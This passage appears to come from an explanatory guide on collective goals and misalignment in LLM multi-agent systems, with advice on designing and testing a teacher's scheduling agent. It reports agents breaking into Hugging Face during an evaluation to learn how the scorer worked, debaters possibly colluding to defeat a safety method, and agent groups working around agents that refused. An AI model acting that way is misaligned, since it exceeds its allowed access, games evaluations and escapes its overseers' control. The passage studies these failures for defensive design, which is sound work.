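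*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) cites work in which groups of three models made more utilitarian moral judgements than individual models. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, warn that assistants acting competently for their own users can still produce poor results for everyone. In July 2026, agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

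A group of agents can produce a shared result without having it as a goal. The agents in the naming game settled on a common letter, but a group with the goal of keeping that letter would change its behaviour if its usual behaviour no longer preserved it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a framework for assessing when several language-model agents act like one agent with a coherent goal. One application is debate, a safety method in which models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. If the debaters colluded, they could effectively form one agent with some other objective, and the method would fail.

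### Designing and testing the whole agent

A developer should state what the whole agent is for and how the planner should settle conflicts between its parts. For the teacher's agent, the rule might be that free evenings take priority over writing hours unless she says otherwise. Copying both statements into each relevant ticket would guard against the loss of constraints that Shen and colleagues saw. But instructions alone only partly restrained the agents that shared a resource, and *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that such systems may need hard limits. For example, the teacher's calendar could reject a fifth booked evening in any week. Hard limits work only for conditions a program can check, so they can't ensure that a free evening is restful.

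Parts that learn should learn from what the whole agent does, because parts that forecast only their own results can leave the agent stuck. The teacher's scheduler, for example, should be scored on chapters written and evenings kept free, not on hours booked. These results arrive late and don't show which part produced them, whereas hours booked give an immediate score. If the agent's models have fixed weights, the developer must also retrain them or add the results to their instructions.

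Developers should test the assembled agent's choices as well as what it and its parts say. A model's account of its goals is only partly reliable, and a model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing groups with strong single models given the same computing budget, because a group may do better just by using more computation. Such comparisons could also show whether teamwork makes conduct worse. Adding a reviewer is not enough, since simple review steps did not close the gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

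No number of tests can rule out every rare failure. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programs that are supposed to print only 1s, but some print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. If an observer can't read the code, the number of 1s they must see before trusting any program of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length. This is a worst case, and developers can at least read an agent's tickets and plans, but it shows why good behaviour in a test can't by itself establish what an agent's goal is.

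To predict what an agent will do in new situations, developers can change one part at a time. If the teacher's evenings disappear from the schedule, they can put the missing sentence back into the scheduler's ticket. If the evenings return, the information was lost in delegation. If not, they can replace the summary with the full record, or use a different model as the scheduler. A longer record of the agent's behaviour would be less useful, because many combinations of goals and mistakes could explain the same behaviour.

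Changing one part of an agent can give a misleading result if other parts compensate. In Shen and colleagues' study, organisations of agents worked around those that refused, so removing one willing agent might not affect the result, even if the willing agents together determined it. Developers would then have to change several parts at once. Even if each part can change in only one way, an agent with ten parts has 1,023 possible combinations of changes, including 10 single changes and 45 pairs.
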